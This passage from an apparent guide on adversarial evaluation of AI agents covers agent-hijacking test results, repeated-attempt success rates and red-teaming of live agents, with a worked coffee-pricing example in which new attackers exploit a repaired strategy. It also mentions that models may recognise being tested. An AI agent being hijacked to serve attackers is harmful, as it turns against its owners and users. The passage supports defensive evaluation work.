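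After every repair, the evaluator should train or recruit a new attacker. The repaired Go programs resisted old attackers but lost to new ones, and language models have shown the same pattern. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* tested an agent based on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases, while the best attack developed for this model succeeded in 81%. The testers developed the new attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, so the attacks were not just fitted to the test. Newer models may have very different rates, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most evaluations still used a fixed attack strategy.

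Evaluators should also test the agent with partners that its developers did not train or choose. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live laboratory environment and trying to break them. The study presents ten cases, which show how such agents can fail but don't measure how often they do.

Testing a language model on simple games is a poor substitute for testing it with unfamiliar partners. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists exploitability among the properties that evaluators should measure, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A model may know the game from its training data or recognise that it is being tested. It may also cooperate because it is bad at pursuing its own interests, which could make it easy to exploit.

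An evaluator also has to decide how many attempts to allow an attacker. CAISI attempted each of five hijacking tasks 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The agent must have resisted some tasks much more reliably than others, so evaluators should report the results for each task. An owner who blocks suspicious customers after a few attempts can use the success rate for that number of attempts, unless attackers can return under a new name or practise on a copy of the agent.

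Finally, the evaluator should repeat the attacks after any update, including changes to a language model's instructions, memory or safety filters. The evaluator should also rerun the ordinary tests each time, because a defence can make an agent less useful. The survey gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but also flags 40% of legitimate behaviour.

### An example of a reported result

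Suppose an evaluator tests a coffee-pricing program that uses the Pavlov strategy, which charges the high price only after days when both sellers charged the same price. The attacker can practise against a copy of the program for 10,000 simulated days but cannot see the code. The attacker's reward is the program's losses.

The attacker discovers Pavlov's known weakness and charges the low price every day. The owner stops this attack by adding a rule. After the rival charges the low price three days in a row, the program charges the low price until the rival charges the high one. But a new attacker with the same budget learns to charge the low price for two days and the high price on the third, which never triggers the rule. The program now earns 10, 40 and 60 euros in turn.

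The table gives the long-run average earnings in euros a day, with tit-for-tat as an alternative.

| Opponent | Pavlov | Repaired Pavlov | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary partners (copies, or a rival who never cuts prices) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Unfamiliar partner that starts low, then copies the program's last price | 46.7 | 46.7 | 50 |
| Old attack: low price every day | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| New attacker | 25 | 36.7 | 40 |

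The evaluator could report the result for the repaired program like this: "Version 2 earns 60 euros a day with ordinary partners. An attacker that practised on a copy for 10,000 simulated days reduced this to 36.7 euros, 3.3 less than the owner could guarantee by always charging the low price. The result applies only to version 2."

If the owner ran version 2 at 500 stalls and a rival attacked all of them, the owner would earn about 11,700 euros a day less than usual. The attacker would average 63.3 euros per stall, more than the 60 it would earn by keeping its price high, so a rival that cared only about its own earnings would have a reason to attack.

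Version 2 still earns more than a program that always charges the low price, unless rivals attack it on more than six days out of seven. But tit-for-tat does at least as well in every row, so the owner should replace the program instead of repairing it again.

This game is small enough to check every possible pattern of prices, and none brings version 2 below 36.7 euros in the long run. For a larger agent, the evaluator would have only a lower bound on the losses, and should publish every training run's result so readers can see how much the worst one depended on luck.
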